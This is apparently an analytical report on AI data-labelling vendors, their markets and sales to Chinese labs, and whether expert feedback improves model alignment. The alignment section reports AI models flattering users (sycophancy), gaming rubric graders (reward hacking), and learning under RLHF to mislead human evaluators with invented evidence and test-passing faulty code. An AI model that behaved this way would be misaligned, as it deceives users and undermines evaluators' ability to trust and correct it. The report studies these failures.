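Small orders are common because labs often leave the buying to individual teams. Palazzolo reports in The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that single teams or even single researchers sign their own contracts, and that Anthropic has tried many different startups. OpenAI has a central data team that manages its vendors. The smaller contracts run from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions, so a startup can reach $10 million in annualized revenue fairly quickly. Reuters put the price of an expert annotation at up to $100, so a $500,000 order would buy at least 5,000, enough for a team to judge a vendor's quality.

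Large customers also split their spending among suppliers. Google was Scale's largest customer but also had a contract with Surge that grew to more than $100 million a year, according to Contrary. Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, before it bought into Scale. A lab that needs programmers, doctors and accountants has good reason to try vendors with different networks of experts. Using several vendors also protects the lab if one raises prices, delivers poor work or suffers a breach.

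Labs can switch suppliers quickly because they keep the data they have already bought and can send the next batch of prompts to someone else. By contrast, a company that drops a piece of software may have to retrain its staff and move its files. Labs can also test a vendor's data by training a model with and without it and comparing the results. In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网 reports that developers have begun to calculate their return on purchased data in this way and have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess.

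This freedom has limits. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor after the breach there, and specialised experts or a complicated RL environment may be hard to replace at short notice. Palazzolo still sees no lasting advantage that protects these startups from competitors. That makes it easier for Labelbox to win a first order from a lab, but it also makes repeat orders less certain.

The danger is greater for vendors that depend on a few buyers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from makers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models. Foody now wants to sell the same training and evaluation services to ordinary businesses. Labelbox's Recursion product is a similar attempt to earn income that doesn't depend on the labs, but Labelbox opened it to customers only in October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they want it.

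### Sales to Chinese labs

Some American vendors also sell to Chinese labs. Forbes reported in 2026 that China's six largest labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data companies. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, names Surge, Mercor, Turing and the smaller AfterQuery as reported sellers, but not Labelbox. None of the four answered his request for comment.

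EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the $500 million is an estimate for data services broadly, with no separate figure for RL environments. Mercor's share seems small. Only about 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Forbes. Based on Mercor's half-year sales, that is between $6 million and $12 million for the quarter. Even at the top of that range, Mercor would account for no more than a tenth of the total, so either other vendors sell far more to China or the estimate is too high.

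Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. He argues that American companies are packaging the country's best expertise for firms with ties to the Chinese military. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) goes further, arguing that the government can stop the sales under existing law. He points out that the government restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has ignored training data, the other key resource that went into strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

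A ban is harder to justify because Chinese labs can also buy from China's own data vendors, which are growing. One of them, UniPat, was in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors, according to 虎嗅网. Cutting Chinese labs off from American suppliers could slow them for a while, especially where they need English-speaking professionals, but it would also send more business to companies like UniPat.

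Labelbox's absence from the list is mildly reassuring for American customers who worry about where their vendors' knowledge goes. But Labelbox could still have Chinese clients, since the list covers only sellers that reporters had identified, and a smaller vendor attracts less scrutiny. Labelbox's claim about "leading U.S. AI labs" doesn't rule this out either, because it doesn't cover customers in other countries.

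## Does expert feedback make AI models better aligned?

Expert feedback can help align a model, which means making it act honestly, harmlessly, and as its developers and users intend. Whether it does depends on what the lab asks the experts to judge and how much time they have. Most of the public evidence shows gains in capability rather than alignment. If annotators all prefer confident or agreeable answers, neither better credentials nor more labels will help.

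Vendors believe AI will always need human judgment. According to Contrary Research, Surge was built on the idea that people must stay involved in making AI safe and capable, no matter how the research advances. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, complains that Arena, a site where the public votes on AI answers, rewards formatting and emojis over accuracy. Sharma and Bornstein make a milder case for Labelbox, presenting its network of professionals as a way to align models with what users expect.

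Critics reply that even careful people reward answers that sound sure or take the user's side. A third group thinks labs can replace most human labels with written principles, AI graders and tasks that a computer can check.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose 90% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, but annotators are careless and record the opposite of their real choice a quarter of the time. The recorded share for A is then:

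0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

The first term counts people who prefer A and record it correctly, and the second counts people who prefer B but record A by mistake. A still wins, but its lead over an even split falls from 40 points to 20.

A lab can make up for careless errors by buying more labels. If errors halve the lead in a close vote, the lab needs about four times as many labels to measure it equally well, because chance variation in a vote share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Labels from annotators who never make such errors are then worth up to about four times as much each. According to Contrary, Surge charges from 50% to ten times more than its competitors. At the top of that range, fewer careless errors alone wouldn't justify the price.

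Now suppose A is correct, B repeats the user's mistake, and 60% of annotators choose B because it seems friendlier. With 100 labels, the lab will measure B's share as 60%, give or take 5 points. With 10,000 labels, the margin shrinks to half a point, which makes the lab more certain of its measurement but doesn't correct the annotators' preference for the wrong answer.

Training can then magnify the bias. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

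(original probability) × exp(βr)

where r is the reward model's score and β measures how hard the lab pushes towards high scores. A 60–40 vote for B multiplies the odds of B over A by 1.5 for each unit of β. If the model originally gave answer B 30% of the time and A otherwise, it gives B 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 5. The reward model has made no mistake here, since it has learned exactly what the annotators preferred.

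### What better annotators add

Surge AI argued for choosing annotators carefully by examining GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments sorted into 27 emotions or "neutral" (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias et al., 2020). Surge asked its own annotators whether the original labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate, and they found serious errors in 308 (The Next Web, July 2022). For example, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." was labeled "love". Google's annotators were native English speakers in India who saw each comment without the surrounding discussion, and Surge argued that they missed American sarcasm and Reddit jokes.

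If Surge is right, the annotators largely made the same errors, so more labels from them would not have fixed the problem. But Surge sells the alternative, its annotators could see the original labels while checking them, and it reported no improvement in a model trained on the corrected data. The knowledge that helped was also familiarity with American internet culture, which people can have without a degree.

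Nvidia tested professional expertise more directly. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and discarded pairs where those three still differed widely.

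A reward model trained only on the 4,918 science comparisons scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, which tests how well a model picks the better answer. One trained on 18,638 general comparisons scored 77.1%. Each label from a specialist may therefore have been more useful, but the prompts also differed, and reward models often learn less from each additional label.

A reward model trained only on the code specialists' choices got 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions right, compared with 59.5% for one trained on general comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause was their guidelines, which asked annotators to consider comments and style as well as correctness, while the test counted only correctness. Even experts who follow their instructions well can teach a model something the lab didn't want.

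### Why people reward agreement

Researchers at Anthropic found signs of sycophancy in the company's own preference data. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then measured which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful answers.

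The team then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually outscored the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers mostly chose the truthful answer, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't experts and couldn't look anything up, so experts with access to sources might have done better.

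On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which was already in wide use. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

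Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users. The experts' judgment proved more accurate, which supports paying for expert feedback. However, the experts had not identified sycophancy as the problem, they worked for OpenAI rather than a vendor, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have shown who was right.

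Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, one reason why users may be worse judges. A person who writes a prompt and then rates the answer may share the mistake in the prompt. Paid annotators often rate answers to other people's prompts, which would give vendors an advantage over thumbs-up data even if the annotators had no credentials.

One study tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. Each question was paired with 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the reward models scored agreement higher on average. Choosing the top-scoring answer from larger batches increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more honest when the reward model scores corrections above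 agreement.

Later work points to post-training more broadly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Dropping an answer because the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training also includes imitating written demonstrations, so preference data may not be the only cause. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness in such measurements: researchers don't check whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Some users might see a change of answer as reasonable.

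### Can AI graders replace the experts?

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model judge which answers were less harmful, using a short list of written principles. For Claude 2, Anthropic used AI judgments for harmlessness and human judgments for helpfulness, as Sharma and colleagues note. AI judgments are cheap and spare people from reading harmful text, but models have their own biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which several teams had used as an annotator, tends to prefer its own answers.

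Much of the recent work is on whether models can write the rubrics they apply. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI judges 1,147 pairs of answers and compared their choices with human preferences. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 60.4% of the time when it wrote its own rubrics and 82.5% of the time with rubrics written by human experts. The gap was 25 to 28 points for six other models.

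The gap between the model's own rubrics and human ones was widest on safety. With one method, Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in 25% of safety pairs using its own rubrics and in 91% using human ones. Random guessing would get 50%, so its own rubrics made it more likely to choose the worse answer.

In one example involving honesty, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric gives credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher.

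Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary work. Other comparisons give mixed results:

| Study | Field | Result for model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| *Writer-R1* | Writing | Guided one model to a score of 0.864, against 0.838 with human-curated rubrics |
| *FinAutoRubric* | Finance | Scores tracked those from expert rubrics |
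| *RubricRAG* | Mostly health | Missed clinical criteria that people had included |
| *Rubricon* | Professional, health and consumer tasks | Rankings agreed only partly with those from expert rubrics |

*Writer-R1* (2026) got its good result with a small model trained to write rubrics, which suggests that labs may not need experts for every kind of work. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) used expert guidance to generate its rubrics, so it reduces experts' work but still needs them. Dhole and Agichtein's *RubricRAG* (2026) showed a model human-written rubrics for similar questions, which brought the model's own rubrics closer to the human standard. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that model-written rubrics predicted human preferences better when the model could see a reference answer.

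The vendor Handshake has published one of the more thorough tests, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separated strong answers from weak ones, and then fill the gaps in it. They ranked eight models' answers with these rubrics and with expert rubrics. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

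Training on the automatic rubrics still raised a small model's score on physicians' criteria by 20.5%. The team didn't train a model on the physicians' own rubrics, so we don't know how much more, if at all, those would have raised the score. The team recommends that experts always review automatic rubrics, but its company supplies experts and would benefit if labs followed that advice.

Faulty rubrics matter more in training than in testing, because a model in training learns to exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained a model on medical and science questions and used three stronger models to check the grader's work. With a weak grader, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.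 The weak grader often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion.

But the stronger grader could not fix flaws in the rubrics. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated automatically, so the result supports having people write or review rubrics, though it doesn't show that experts would have foreseen the problem.

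Tasks that a computer can check also depend on human judgment. A grader can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, but someone has to choose tests that catch the likely errors. Automation could sharply cut the number of human labels and make each remaining human decision more important, because one bad criterion can affect thousands of graded answers.

### Honesty and safety, or mainly capability?

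Nvidia's results allow a fairly direct check, because the team trained the same starting model on several datasets. These are the scores on three parts of RM-Bench:

| Training data | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's earlier general human data | 74.1% | 63.7% | 93.8% |
| INF-ORM, a mix of human and AI labels | 72.1% | 61.7% | 94.8% |
| New English data: general, science and code | 84.5% | 69.3% | 90.4% |
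| New data in other languages | 82.4% | 66.8% | 94.1% |

The new English data raised the math score by about ten points and the code score by nearly six, but the safety score fell by more than three. Wang and colleagues had removed potentially unsafe prompts before the annotators started, so the experts were not asked to teach the reward model about safety. The lower score is a reason not to assume that expert feedback in one subject improves a model's conduct in general.

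RubricBench suggests that people can help with honesty and safety by writing criteria for them. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, also found that human revision made rubrics stricter, mostly by correcting criteria that were too permissive or vague. But both results concern how well graders judge, and neither shows that a model trained on the human-written criteria behaves better.

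Labs also have commercial reasons to put capability first. When OpenAI left Scale, it wanted expertise for reasoning models and agents. Training on physics solutions or accounting tasks may make a model more useful without changing whether it admits ignorance or contradicts a user.

### Judging work beyond one's own ability

Expert feedback becomes less reliable when the expert can't tell whether an answer is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

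After RLHF, people approved more of the models' work, although the models had barely improved. In one version of the reading test, evaluators approved 41% of incorrect answers before training and 65% afterwards. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty code that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

People with no time limit produced the correct answers in the reading test, so the experiment shows the danger of haste more clearly than any limit on human ability. Vendors can sell more time as well as more expertise. Meta's GIM test took about 11 hours per problem, which left far more time to catch a persuasive mistake.

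More time won't help if nobody can solve the problem. A rubric may help a little, because checking an answer against criteria is often easier than writing a good answer. Tkachenko and colleagues found that expert-written answers in HealthBench, a medical test, scored poorly on the test's own expert rubrics. Perhaps experts used the rubrics to ask for better answers than they would write themselves. But the rubrics may also reward long, complete answers over the brief ones that experts consider sufficient, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

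### Do some vendors produce better-aligned models?

None of these studies compares vendors on how honest or safe the resulting models are. Nvidia's comes closest, because Scale AI managed the annotators for the English data while another company, Translated, managed those for the other languages.

Long wrong answers lowered accuracy more for the English reward model than for the one trained on Translated's data. The English model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. The other model's rate fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. Wang and colleagues also noticed that Scale's annotators gave stronger verdicts and suggested that the vendor's training might be one reason. But the languages, prompts and annotators' qualifications all differed, so the results can't show which vendor did better work.

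To compare vendors fairly, a lab would give each one the same prompts, answers, guidelines and budget, train a copy of the same model on each vendor's data, and measure how often each copy gives in to a mistaken user. Labs could run this comparison privately, as they already do with simpler tests of purchased data. They have little reason to publish the result, since competitors would learn from it which supplier to use.
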